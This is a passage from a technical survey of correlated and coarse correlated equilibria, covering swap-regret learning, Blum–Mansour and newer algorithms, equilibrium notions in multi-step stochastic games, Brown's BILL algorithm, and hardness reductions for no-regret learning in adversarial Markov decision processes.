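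Averaging two CEs always gives another CE, which is not true of Nash equilibria. In Chicken, (Dare, Careful) and (Careful, Dare) are both Nash equilibria, so tossing a visible coin to choose between them is a CE. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the players' actions are not independent.

Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, so a CE always exists. The linear program for finding one has N^M unknowns, so writing it out is practical for two players but not for many. For games with a short description, *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) cites earlier work that finds a CE in polynomial time with the ellipsoid method, although the polynomial is large.

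### Committing before the advice arrives

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which Moulin and Vial introduced in 1978, only has to withstand players who decide in advance to ignore the mediator. For every player i and every fixed action c,

Σ D(a) · [ rᵢ(c, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(a) ] ≤ 0, where the sum runs over all joint actions.

Summing the CE inequalities for a fixed c over all recommendations b gives the CCE inequality, so every CE is a CCE. With two actions per player the two notions coincide, because a player who commits to one action, such as Dare, changes her behaviour only when she would have been told to play the other, Careful.

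With more actions, a CCE can recommend only strictly dominated actions. Let two players each choose 1, 2, 1′ or 2′. A player earns 1 if the numbers match and loses 0.2 if her own action has a prime. Whatever the other player does, 1 earns 0.2 more than 1′, and 2 earns 0.2 more than 2′, so the primed actions are strictly dominated. Suppose the mediator recommends (1′, 1′) half the time and (2′, 2′) otherwise. Each player earns 0.8. A player who commits in advance to 1 or 2 matches only half the time and earns 0.5, and one who commits to 1′ or 2′ earns 0.3, so this is a CCE. It would still be one if the penalty for a prime were 0.5.

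This distribution is not a CE, because a player who is told to play 1′ learns that the other will play 1′ too, and can earn 1 by switching to 1. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) notes that a recommendation can leak information about the other players' actions, which the CCE condition ignores. A CE never recommends a strictly dominated action. In an ε-approximate CE of this game, a player is told to play a primed action with probability at most 5ε, because switching to the unprimed version would gain her 0.2 each time.

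Definitions of approximate CE differ. The definition here, which Peng and Rubinstein use and Brown also uses, lets a player apply any swap function φ, which replaces each recommended action b with φ(b), and requires that no φ gains more than ε in total. Some papers use a weaker definition, which lets her change her response to only one recommendation. Peng and Rubinstein note that, under the weaker definition, players who all choose uniformly at random are already in a 1/N-approximate CE of any game.

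### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose the players play the same game for T rounds. In round t, player i plays b with probability xₜ(b), and uₜ(b) is the expected reward of b given the others' mixed strategies in that round. Her external regret, or simply regret, is what the best fixed action would have added to her total:

max over c of Σₜ uₜ(c) − Σₜ Σ_b xₜ(b) uₜ(b).

Her swap regret is what the best swap function would have added:

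max over φ of Σₜ Σ_b xₜ(b) [ uₜ(φ(b)) − uₜ(b) ].

Peng and Rubinstein illustrate swap regret with a weather forecaster. If it rained on 40 per cent of the days when she forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain, she regrets not having forecast 40 per cent on those days.

Low regret for every player gives an equilibrium. Let D pick one of the T rounds at random and then draw each player's action from her strategy in that round. For any φ, player i's gain from applying φ to the recommendations of D is

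E_D[ rᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(a) ] = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_b xₜ(b) [ uₜ(φ(b)) − uₜ(b) ],

because D gives every round equal weight and the players draw independently within a round. The right-hand side is at most her swap regret divided by T. If every player's swap regret is at most εT, then D is an ε-approximate CE. Taking only constant functions φ gives the same result for external regret and CCE.

The proof does not require any player's strategy to converge. If the players of Chicken alternate forever between (Dare, Careful) and (Careful, Dare), their average play is the coin-toss plan. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, stress that an average of product distributions need not be a product, which is why learning leads to a CCE but not, in general, to a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, however, the players' average strategies do approach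 a Nash equilibrium.

The standard way to keep regret low is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(η · its total reward so far), for a small step size η. If she learns the rewards of all her actions after each round, her regret is at most 2√(T log N), whatever the others do. So 4 log N/ε² rounds are enough for an ε-approximate CCE, or about 1,840 rounds when N = 100 and ε = 0.1.

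Players can have low regret and still play dominated actions. Two players who alternate between (1′, 1′) and (2′, 2′) have negative regret, because every fixed action would have earned them less. But Hedge players would not do this, because after t rounds the weight of 1′ is exp(−0.2ηt) times the weight of 1.

### Blum and Mansour's construction

Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The player runs one copy of the algorithm for each of her N actions. In every round, copy b proposes a distribution q_b over the actions. The player makes these proposals the rows of a matrix Q and plays the distribution x that satisfies x = xQ. She then gives copy b the round's rewards multiplied by x(b).

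The equation x = xQ means that if the player draws an action b from x and replaces it with an action drawn from copy b's proposal, the final action still has distribution x. Suppose that in Chicken the Careful copy proposes Careful with probability 0.8 and the Dare copy proposes Careful with probability 0.4. Then x plays Careful with probability 2/3, since 2/3 · 0.8 + 1/3 · 0.4 = 2/3. Because x = xQ, the player's actual reward equals the sum of the rewards credited to the copies. Copy b has low regret, so it does nearly as well as if it had always proposed φ(b). Summing over the copies shows that the player does nearly as well as if she had applied φ throughout, and that her swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets.

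Copy b is responsible for a share x(b) of each round, and these shares add up to 1. With full information, total swap regret is therefore about √(NT log N), so average swap regret falls to ε after about N log N/ε² rounds. Solving x = xQ in every round is the main computational bottleneck, according to *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024).

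Under bandit feedback, the player can estimate the whole reward vector by dividing the reward she sees by the probability of the action she drew and entering zero for every other action. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and a single bandit learner's regret grows to about √(NT log N). Brown uses Blum and Mansour's bound, which is N times larger and leads to about N³ log N/ε² rounds. Later algorithms take the copies' shares into account and need about N² log N/ε². For N = 10 and ε = 0.1, with the hidden constants set to 1, Brown's bound gives about 230,000 rounds, the later one 23,000, and full information 2,300.

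None of these numbers depends on N^M, because each player compares only her own N actions and the others affect her only through the N rewards she faces in each round. The guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, so it holds however complicated the game is. The resulting plan is also small, with MN probabilities for each of T rounds. For ten players with ten actions each, that is 100 numbers per round, whereas an arbitrary distribution over their joint actions has ten billion entries.

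### Fewer rounds when there are many actions

For constant ε, achieving low external regret takes about log N rounds, while Blum and Mansour's algorithm for swap regret takes about N log N. Blum and Mansour asked whether this gap was necessary. In 2023 Peng and Rubinstein, and independently Dagan and colleagues, showed that it is unnecessary if the player can commit to a probability distribution in each round and learn the rewards of all her actions. The two groups found nearly the same algorithm.

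The player runs K copies of Hedge and plays the average of their strategies. Copy k changes its strategy only every H^(k−1) rounds and restarts after H such periods. Let A_k be the total reward from choosing the best fixed action separately in each block of H^k rounds. Copy k's strategy is fixed within each period, so no swap function can earn more than the best action for that period. Over the whole run, these best actions earn A_{k−1} in total. Since Hedge has low regret over each block of H periods, copy k earns at least A_k minus a small error. Its swap regret is therefore at most A_{k−1} − A_k plus the error. Summed over all copies, these bounds give A₀ − A_K plus the errors, and A₀ − A_K is at most T. The player's swap regret is at most the average over the copies, which is at most T/K plus the average error. With K = 2/ε and H = 16 log N/ε², the swap regret is at most εT after T =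 H^K rounds.

The number of rounds is polylogarithmic in N but exponential in 1/ε. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the new algorithm needs about 10^81 rounds, while Blum and Mansour's needs roughly 700,000. Even at ε = 1/2, the new algorithm is faster only once N reaches about 10^11. It is useful mainly when an action is a complete plan for a game with several steps, which makes N extremely large. Both papers also prove that no algorithm can do much better against arbitrary rewards, because any algorithm needs either nearly N/ε² rounds or a number of rounds exponential in some power of 1/ε.

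In two-player games, an approximate CE also takes fewer queries to find than an approximate Nash equilibrium. Peng and Rubinstein estimate rewards by sampling the other players' strategies, which lets them find an ε-approximate CE with MN · (log MN)^O(1/ε) queries to the reward table. With two players and constant ε, this is nearly linear in N, whereas an approximate Nash equilibrium requires nearly N² queries.

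With bandit feedback, Dagan and colleagues reach swap regret εT in N · (log N/ε)^O(1/ε) rounds. For constant ε, this matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) extends the method to problems where each action is a combination of d elements. In these problems, no learner can guarantee swap regret of T^p for a constant p < 1 while T is far from exponential in d.

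### Faster learning when everyone uses the same algorithm

Against arbitrary opponents, regret of about √T is unavoidable. In self-play, a player's rewards change only when the other players change their strategies, which they do slowly. Optimistic Hedge therefore counts the latest rewards twice, using them as a guess at the next ones. In 2015 Syrgkanis and colleagues bounded each player's regret by a term that grows with the changes in her rewards, minus a term that grows with the changes in her own strategy. These terms largely cancel when the bounds are summed over all players.

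That controls the sum of the regrets, but one player's very negative regret can offset another's large positive one, as Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) explain in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) addresses this by slowing down a player who is far ahead of every fixed action. In August 2026 Liu and colleagues gave the first bound that does not depend on T. They predict rewards from a cascade of M moving averages instead of from the last round alone. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) independently obtained another such bound in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*.

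Soleymani and Piliouras returned to predicting from the last round only, and reduced the dependence on M by measuring movement with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. For players who randomise independently, the squared distances simply add up. The table, based on their comparison, gives each player's external regret in self-play, up to constant factors:

| Year | Algorithm | Regret after T rounds |
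|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Optimistic algorithms (Syrgkanis and colleagues) | √M · log N · T^(1/4) |
| 2021 | Optimistic Hedge | M · log N · (log T)⁴ |
| 2025 | *Cautious Optimism* | M · (log N)² · log T |
| 2026 | Liu and colleagues | M²¹ · (log N)⁴ |
| 2026 | Abbadi and colleagues | M³ · (log N)² |
| 2026 | Soleymani and Piliouras | √M · log N |

*Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) matches the last bound with a version of Optimistic Hedge that adapts its step size to how far ahead or behind a player is. With a small fixed step size, Optimistic Hedge also has regret independent of T, but Dagan, Eisen, Erez and Koren (2026) showed that this constant can be exponential in MN.

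Constant regret means that the error of the CCE shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T, but the constants matter in practice. Soleymani and Piliouras prove a bound of 96√M(2 + log N), which is about 1,300 for ten players with ten actions. This bound guarantees ε = 0.1 after about 13,000 rounds, while plain Hedge needs only about 920. The newer bound is better only for ε below about 0.007.

*Hedging in games* (2020) points out that swap regret is harder to control in self-play because the solution of x = xQ can change a lot when Q changes slightly. Suppose there are two actions and each copy puts probability 0.001 on switching to the other action. Then x is half and half. If one copy's probability rises to 0.003, x moves to 1/4 and 3/4. *Hedging in games* still proved a swap-regret bound that grows as T^(1/4). *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) cites a later bound of M · N^(5/2)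 · log T. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (Pollatos and Marchesi, 2026) reports that Tsuchiya reduced log T to its square root in 2026 and that Mai then removed the dependence on T altogether. Mai's bound is still polynomial in N, so it does not help when N is exponentially large.

All of these self-play rates assume that each player learns the exact expected reward of every action after every round. Under bandit feedback, a player's estimates vary with each random draw even if nobody changes strategy, so the last round predicts the next one poorly and the cancellation argument no longer holds.

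## Correlated equilibria in games with several steps

In a one-shot game, the mediator recommends one action to each player. In a game with H steps, the mediator needs a recommendation for every state and step, and can either give players all of them before the first step or reveal each one when play reaches that state and step. Theorists have defined several versions of correlated equilibrium for such games, which differ in which deviations they rule out and in what the recommendations may depend on.

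### When a player sees her recommendations

Let D be a distribution over joint policies π = (π₁, …, π_M), where each πᵢ assigns one action to every state and step. The mediator draws π from D, and every player knows D. Player i's value from the start of the game is Vᵢ(π).

Suppose a player has to decide before the episode, without seeing any recommendation, whether to ignore the mediator. D is a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE) if she cannot gain by committing to another policy ψ:

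E_D[ Vᵢ(ψ, π₋ᵢ) ] ≤ E_D[ Vᵢ(π) ] for every i and every ψ.

Now suppose the mediator privately shows each player her complete policy πᵢ before the first step. She can then replace it with any other policy φ(πᵢ). D is a normal-form CE if

E_D[ Vᵢ(φ(πᵢ), π₋ᵢ) ] ≤ E_D[ Vᵢ(π) ] for every i and every φ.

This is the ordinary correlated equilibrium of a very large one-shot game in which each action is a complete policy. With ten states, ten actions and three steps, each player has 10^30 Markov policies, so the linear program for one-shot games is too large to solve.

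In an extensive-form CE (EFCE), the mediator reveals πᵢ(s, h) only when play reaches state s at step h. In the version that Brown uses, a deviating player applies a swap function f, which may vary with the state and the step. She plays f(πᵢ(s, h), s, h) wherever the mediator recommends πᵢ(s, h). Writing f∘πᵢ for the resulting policy, the condition is

E_D[ Vᵢ(f∘πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ] ≤ E_D[ Vᵢ(π) ] for every i and every f.

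In an ε-approximate version, the left-hand side may exceed the right by ε, or by εH in Brown's convention.

| Concept | What a player has seen when she chooses an action | How she may deviate |
|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | No recommendations | Commit to one policy ψ |
| EFCE | The recommendation for the current state and step | Replace it according to f |
| Normal-form CE | Her recommendations for all states and steps | Switch to any policy φ(πᵢ) |

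A player who sees more has more ways to deviate, so fewer distributions satisfy the equilibrium condition. Every normal-form CE is an EFCE, because a player who has seen her whole policy can carry out any rule f by setting φ(πᵢ) = f∘πᵢ. Brown proves that every EFCE is also an NFCCE. A player can commit to ψ by using the swap function f(b, s, h) = ψ(s, h), which ignores the recommended action b. The EFCE condition rules out any gain from this f, so she gains nothing by committing to ψ. Every Nash equilibrium is a normal-form CE, because the players randomise independently and a player therefore learns nothing about the others from her own policy.

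If H = 1, an NFCCE is just a CCE, and a normal-form CE and an EFCE are both ordinary CEs, so the matching game with primed actions in the previous section has an NFCCE that is not an EFCE.

*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) compares these concepts with several others. In an extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium, a player decides at each decision point, before she hears the recommendation there, whether to deviate. This concept is weaker than EFCE and stronger than NFCCE. Agent-form correlated equilibrium treats each decision point of a player as a separate agent. It is weaker than EFCE because it ignores deviations that benefit a player only if she changes her behaviour at two points together.

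### A coin toss in Go-or-Wait

In one plan, the mediator tells both players to Wait and tosses a fair coin to decide who should play Dare in X and who should play Careful.

Suppose the mediator reveals this plan step by step. At step 1 each player knows only that she has an even chance of either role in X, so waiting is worth (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 to her. Going is worth 1 + 3 = 4, so she waits. She also obeys in X, since the coin toss is a CE of Chicken. Nobody gains by deviating, so the plan is an EFCE.

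Now suppose each player sees her whole policy at the start. The player whose policy contains Careful expects only 2 from waiting, so she chooses Go and earns 4. A player who switches to Go whenever she sees Careful raises her average from 4.5 to (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5, so the plan is not a normal-form CE.

Some plans remain equilibria under early disclosure. Under the best symmetric CE of Chicken, a player who sees Careful in her policy still expects 14/3 in X, which is more than the 4 she would get from Go. Waiting and then following this CE is a normal-form CE, worth 5.25 to each player.

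Whether a mediator can conceal later recommendations depends on the application. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traffic coordinator that sends autonomous vehicles their complete routing policies before they leave. Each vehicle can inspect its policy, so only a normal-form CE ensures that no vehicle gains by deviating. An EFCE is enough if the coordinator stays in contact and sends each instruction only when the vehicle reaches the relevant junction.

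### What a recommendation may depend on

D can link recommendations at different steps. Suppose that in a longer version of Go-or-Wait, two players who both Wait play Chicken twice, and a player who chooses Go earns 8 in total. The mediator tosses one coin. On heads, player 1 Dares in the first round and is Careful in the second, while player 2 does the opposite. On tails, they swap roles. Each player earns 7 + 2 = 9 either way, so she Waits even if she sees her whole policy in advance. This is a normal-form CE.

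If the mediator tosses a new coin for each round, the average is still 9, but a quarter of the time the mediator tells a given player to be Careful in both rounds. If she sees both instructions in advance, she expects 4 and chooses Go. This plan is therefore an EFCE but not a normal-form CE.

With fresh coins, the plan is a Markov joint policy, which draws the joint action from a distribution π(s, h) that depends only on the current state and step. A Markov joint policy is a Markov CCE if no player can gain by committing to another policy in advance, and a Markov CE if no player can gain by applying a swap function f(b, s, h) to their recommendations. The single-coin plan is not Markov, because the second recommendation depends on what happened in the first round. The two plans for the longer game therefore show that neither the set of normal-form CEs nor the set of Markov CEs contains the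 other.

Every Markov CE is a Markov CCE, by Brown's argument. Every Markov CCE is also an NFCCE, because an episode visits each pair of state and step at most once, so the mediator can draw the joint action for each pair on arrival or draw all of them independently before the episode starts, with the same result. A distribution D with this independence is called a "product across pairs".

A Markov policy is far smaller than a general D, though it may still cover N^M joint actions at each state and step. Some learning algorithms instead produce correlated policies that depend on the history. If a Markov policy's recommendations also cannot depend on the step number, even a CCE is hard to compute.

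### Brown's EFCE and the original

Von Stengel and Forges (2008) defined the EFCE in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*. It applies to extensive-form games, which represent play as a tree with one player moving at each node. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an information set. Before the game starts, a device generates a recommended move for every information set, and a player learns each recommendation only when she reaches that set.

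In the original definition, a player deciding whether to deviate at an information set may also use her earlier recommendations. Brown's swap functions depend only on the current recommendation, so they leave out some deviations. For example, suppose Go-or-Wait had two equivalent ways to Wait, and the mediator chose between them according to what player 2 will do in X. Player 1 could remember which one the mediator recommended and exploit that information in X, but no function f(b, s, h) can express that deviation.

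Brown's restriction is harmless because his algorithms produce only products across pairs. In such a product, earlier recommendations contain no information about what the others will do at later steps, so a player loses nothing by forgetting them. Brown's EFCEs that are products across pairs are exactly the Markov CEs.

One could also write the stochastic game as a tree and apply the original definition. The tree can represent simultaneous moves by having one player move first without the other seeing the move. However, it needs a separate node for every path to a state. Go-or-Wait has two states at step 2, but its tree has four positions there. X occurs once, and Y occurs three times because three joint actions lead to it.

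At each step, a path can branch into N^M joint actions and then into S next states. With two players, two actions each and two states, the tree can have 8^9, or about 134 million, positions at step 10, although the game has only 20 pairs of state and step. Algorithms that run in time polynomial in the size of the tree can therefore take time exponential in H.

### Backward induction with a simulator

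Now suppose that an algorithm has a simulator of the game. Brown's algorithm for this setting is Backward-Inductive Local Learning (BILL), and it works as follows:

1. For each state s at step H, M simulated players repeatedly play the one-shot game there. Each chooses actions with Blum and Mansour's bandit algorithm. The algorithm records their joint actions and each player's average reward, V̂ᵢ(s, H).
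2. For each state at step H − 1, they do the same, but player i's reward in each round is now rᵢ(s, a, H−1) + V̂ᵢ(s′, H), where s′ is the next state that the simulator returns.
3. The algorithm continues in this way back to step 1.
4. The final plan draws one of the recorded joint actions at random at each state and step, independently of the other pairs.

Low swap regret makes the recorded joint actions at each pair an approximate CE of the one-shot game there. The record also ensures that earlier steps use the right values. Chicken has many CEs with different values, and the choice among them affects what players want to do at step 1, as it does with Nash equilibria. If a mediator used the values of one equilibrium to compute the earlier steps but then recommended another, players could have a reason to deviate.

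Two sources of randomness complicate this. The next state is random, so the learners' rewards are noisy, and the regret bound applies to the rewards they received, not to expected rewards. Brown shows that averaging over enough rounds makes this difference small for all N^N swap functions at once, which adds at most a factor of about log(1/ε). The regret bound also holds only on average over the learners' own random choices, so one run can go badly. Brown therefore restarts the learners many times. Keeping the deviation from the average within η, with failure probability of order δ, takes 2 log(5M/δ)/η² runs, or about 1,700 for ten players, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

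The total cost is polynomial in M, N, S, H and 1/ε, and it does not grow with N^M.

The guarantee covers every state, including those that play never reaches under the final plan. Daskalakis and colleagues call a Markov CCE with this guarantee "perfect". They note that such equilibria are easy to compute when the game is known and the policy may vary with the step, but that players who only go through episodes cannot learn them. Such players cannot jump to a state of their choice, which is the difficulty Brown's main algorithm has to deal with.

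### How errors add up

BILL's one-shot equilibria and value estimates are both approximate. Let gₕ be the most any player can gain by deviating from step h onwards, starting in any state. Let eₕ be the largest error in the value estimates for step h. Suppose that at every pair, no player can gain more than ℓ by applying a swap function in the one-shot game the learners actually played, and that sampling adds at most ν to the error of each value estimate.

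If a player deviates at step h, the learners have ensured that she gains at most ℓ according to the estimated values of the next states. The estimates may undervalue the state she reaches by deviating and overvalue the one she reaches by obeying, which together add up to 2eₕ₊₁. From step h + 1 on, she can gain at most another gₕ₊₁. So

gₕ ≤ ℓ + 2eₕ₊₁ + gₕ₊₁  and  eₕ ≤ ν + eₕ₊₁,

and both quantities are zero after the last step. It follows that eₕ ≤ (H − h + 1)ν, and adding up the gains gives

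g₁ ≤ Hℓ + H(H − 1)ν.

For ten steps, ℓ = 0.05 and ν = 0.005 keep the total gain below 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. Rewards from step 1 on can total 10, so the value estimates have to be accurate to one part in 2,000. The required accuracy rises only polynomially with H, because errors add across steps rather than multiply.

The bound on the later gains relies on the plan being a product across pairs. If the recommendation at step h revealed something about step h + 1, a player could use it there to gain more than gₕ₊₁.

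Brown states only a polynomial bound for BILL. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) gives a much sharper bound for a Markov CCE, which is a weaker target than BILL's. Its algorithm needs about H⁴ · S · MN/ε² samples from the simulator, up to logarithmic factors, where ε bounds the total gain from deviating. When the number of players is fixed, no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For ten players with ten actions each, 100 states, ten steps and ε = 1, the bound is about 10^8 samples, whereas sampling every combination of state, step and joint action once would take 10^13.

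To avoid that, an algorithm has to choose its samples adaptively. With a single decision-maker, sampling every state and action equally often is enough. With several players, Li and colleagues draw joint actions from the learners' current strategies, so they take few samples of combinations the players are unlikely to choose.

### When there are too many states to visit

BILL has to solve a one-shot game at every state, which is impossible if the states are, for example, all the positions of a complicated board game. Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2000), in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, had already found a way to avoid this, though their method has a different drawback. They begin with ordinary backward induction for two players, using a fixed rule that picks one Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, and prove that any such rule produces a Nash equilibrium of the whole game.

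Their second algorithm, SparseGame, plans only for the players' current state. For each joint action there, it draws m next states from the simulator, calls itself on each with one fewer step to go, and averages the returned values. It then applies the selection rule to the resulting one-shot game. The required m is of order (H³/ε²) log(H/ε) + H log(N/ε), which does not depend on S, so the state space can be infinite.

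However, the number of calls multiplies with each step of look-ahead. For example, with two players, two actions each, ε = 0.1, two steps of look-ahead and a hidden constant of 1, m is about 2,400, each call makes about 9,600 further calls, and choosing one action takes about 92 million. The number of calls also grows exponentially with the number of players, because the algorithm samples every joint action. BILL avoids the exponential growth in players by letting learners decide which joint actions to try, and the exponential growth in look-ahead steps by storing the value of each state instead of recomputing it along every path.

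Errors accumulate in SparseGame much as they do in BILL. At each step, a player loses at most 2ε relative to her best response, so she loses at most 2Hε over H steps.

Kearns and colleagues require both players to follow the same run of the algorithm, including its random samples. Nash equilibria can change abruptly when payoffs change slightly, so two separate runs might select different ones. In X, player 1's run could select (Dare, Careful) and player 2's (Careful, Dare). Both players would then Dare and earn nothing. The shared samples act as a common seed, so the players reach a correlated equilibrium even though the algorithm selects a Nash equilibrium at every state. Brown classifies the result as an EFCE.

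### Backward induction when players see the whole plan

Backward induction can fail to produce a normal-form CE. For instance, BILL might return the coin-toss plan for Go-or-Wait. It works backward using the average value of X, 4.5, but a player who has seen her whole policy knows whether X is worth 7 or 2 to her.

Anagnostides and colleagues repair the procedure by solving each one-shot game for a constant-expectation CE, a concept that Sorin introduced in 1998. This is a CE in which a player who obeys the mediator expects the same reward whichever action the mediator recommends. For example, if two players each earn 1 for choosing the same number and a coin flip decides which of two numbers both are told to choose, each expects 1 whichever number she is told. If matching on one of the numbers paid only 1/2, the plan would still be a CE, but the expected reward would depend on the recommendation.

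Chicken has no constant-expectation CEs beyond its three Nash equilibria. A player told to play Careful obeys only if she thinks the other will Dare with probability at least 1/3, so she expects at most 14/3. A player told to Dare obeys only if she thinks that probability is at most 1/3, so she expects at least 14/3. If a player sometimes receives each recommendation, her two expected payoffs are equal only if the probability is exactly 1/3 after both. The players' actions are then independent, and the plan is the mixed equilibrium. If she always receives the same recommendation, the other player has a unique best response, and the plan is one of the two pure equilibria.

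If the players use a constant-expectation CE at every state and the draws are independent across states, a player who sees her whole policy learns nothing about her expected value at any later state. The values the algorithm computes by backward induction therefore stay correct. This condition is sufficient but not necessary in a given game, as the plan worth 5.25 shows.

To find such a CE approximately, the algorithm tries every combination of expected rewards on a fine grid, one reward per player, and solves a linear program for each combination. The running time is S · (NH/ε)^O(M), which is polynomial for a fixed number of players. Earlier methods for normal-form CE took time exponential in 1/ε.

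With many players, the computation needed is again exponential. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if recommendations must be independent across states, finding a normal-form CE is PPAD-hard even with two steps and two actions per player, once ε is of order 1/M. It is also PPAD-hard for three players if ε is exponentially small. This hardness does not apply to plans that link recommendations across states, such as the single coin for two rounds of Chicken.

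In extensive-form games, where players may not see everything that has happened, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding even one normal-form CE. Cheval and colleagues proved that finding one with high social welfare is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In some of their games, every optimal normal-form CE mixes over exponentially many joint policies. For EFCEs and NFCCEs, the same problem is only NP-complete. The best Nash equilibrium is probably easier to find than the best normal-form CE, whereas in one-shot games the best CE is easier to find.

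## Why no-regret learning does not carry over to stochastic games

In a one-shot game, each player can keep her regret low whatever the others do, and players who all do so reach a correlated equilibrium. The same approach would be attractive in a game with several steps, because it needs no simulator and no assumption about how the others learn. One can treat each complete policy as a single action. If the players use the joint policies π¹, …, π^T in T episodes, player i's regret is

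max over ψ of Σₜ [ Vᵢ(ψ, πᵗ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ) ].

If every player's regret is at most εT, drawing one of the T joint policies at random gives an ε-approximate NFCCE, by the same argument as in one-shot games. Keeping regret low is difficult because there are so many policies and the opponents can influence which states a player visits.

### A decision process that changes every episode

A player whose opponents use fixed Markov policies faces an ordinary Markov decision process. When the opponents change their policies between episodes, both her expected rewards and her transition probabilities change. In Go-or-Wait, waiting at step 1 takes player 1 to X if player 2 also waits, and to Y if player 2 chooses Go. Player 1's reward in X also depends on whether player 2 Dares there. In the worst case, the opponents may choose any policies in any order, and the player faces an adversarial Markov decision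 process.

Suppose the player learns, after each episode, the complete decision process she has just faced. She could then run Hedge with one weight for each Markov policy. The number of episodes Hedge needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. A player with ten states, ten actions and three steps has 10^30 policies, and about 28,000 episodes bring her average regret down to a tenth of the largest possible total reward. However, she has to update 10^30 weights after every episode.

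For one-shot games, a no-regret algorithm needs only N weights. Brown proves that for stochastic games, no algorithm with polynomial computing time per episode has regret of order T^(1−δ) · poly(S) for any δ > 0, even when H = 3, unless NP ⊆ BPP. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error, and few theorists expect it to contain NP.

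### Turning a formula into decision processes

The proof starts from 3-SAT. Each clause becomes a small decision process whose states are the variables, and the player's two actions are True and False. For the clause "x or not-y or z", the episode starts in state x. If the player answers True, she earns 1 and the episode is effectively over. Otherwise she moves to y, where False earns 1. If she answers True there, she moves to z, where True earns 1. She earns nothing if all three answers fail.

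A policy that answers according to a satisfying assignment earns 1 in each of these processes. Conversely, a policy that earns 1 in each process yields a satisfying assignment only if it gives each variable the same truth value wherever it appears, but a Markov policy may answer True for x at step 1 and False at step 2. Brown creates six processes for each clause, one for every order of its variables, and reads an assignment off the policy's answers for each order. This fails because a variable that comes first in one clause may come second in another.

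Five variables are enough for a counterexample. Every three of them give two clauses, "at least one is true" and "at least one is false". No assignment satisfies all 20 clauses, because at least three of any five truth values are equal. Yet a policy that answers True at step 1 and False at step 2 gets a reward of 1 in all 120 of Brown's processes.

Four extra processes per variable repair the proof, and then a single order per clause is enough. Two of them compare the answers at steps 1 and 2, and both start in state x:

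- In one, True earns 1 at step 1. After False, the player stays in x, and False earns 1 at step 2.
- In the other, False earns 1 at step 1. After True, the player stays in x, and True earns 1 at step 2.

A policy earns 1 in both processes if it gives the same answer at both steps, and in only one of them if it changes its answer. The other two processes compare steps 2 and 3 in the same way, after a first step in a waiting state. A formula with m clauses and n variables therefore becomes K = m + 4n processes. If the formula is satisfiable, some policy earns 1 in all of them. If not, every Markov policy fails in at least one, so its average over the K processes is at most 1 − 1/K.

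A learner now plays T episodes, each in one of the K processes drawn at random. If the formula is satisfiable, the best fixed policy earns T, so a learner with low regret earns nearly T. If it is unsatisfiable, the learner earns at most T(1 − 1/K) on average, because each process is drawn independently of what came before. Regret of T^(1−δ) · poly(S) falls below T/(2K) once T is a large enough polynomial in the size of the formula. For the five-variable formula, K is 40 and there are seven states, so a learner with regret S√T needs about 314,000 episodes. The learner's total reward then shows, with a small chance of error, whether the formula is satisfiable, which would put 3-SAT in BPP.

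For this last step, Brown uses an "online-to-batch" conversion, which extracts one good policy from the history of play. MAX-3-SAT asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible, and satisfying more than 7/8 of them is hard. Combined with this hardness result, the conversion would show that even a policy within a factor of 7/8 of the best is hard to find. The repaired reduction does not give the 7/8 factor, but it still gives a smaller constant gap if it starts from formulas in which each variable appears in only a few clauses.

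The argument also assumes that the learner commits to a Markov policy for each episode. A learner who remembers the earlier states knows all three variables by step 3. If she has learned the formula and only one clause contains those three variables, she knows which answer wins. She can then earn 1 in every clause process even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

### An earlier result based on noisy parities

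In *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013), Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues obtained a hardness result that covers learners with memory. The result relies on a stronger assumption and needs a horizon that grows with the number of states.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues start from the problem of learning parity with noise. A learner sees strings of n bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd, but some of the labels are wrong. If all the labels were correct, the learner could find the hidden set by solving linear equations. The best algorithm they cite for the noisy problem takes time 2^O(n/log n), and cryptographers have built encryption schemes that rely on the problem's difficulty.

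The reduction turns each string into a graph with two rows of nodes. A path starts in the upper row and may change rows at position i only if the i-th bit is 1. The last edge has loss 0 if the row matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. Consider a policy that changes rows whenever it can at the hidden positions and nowhere else. On the string 101 with hidden positions 1 and 2, it changes rows at position 1, stays at position 2 because the bit is 0, and stays at position 3 because that position isn't hidden. It ends in the lower row, which represents odd parity. So a learner that does nearly as well as the best fixed policy also predicts the labels nearly as well as the hidden parity does.

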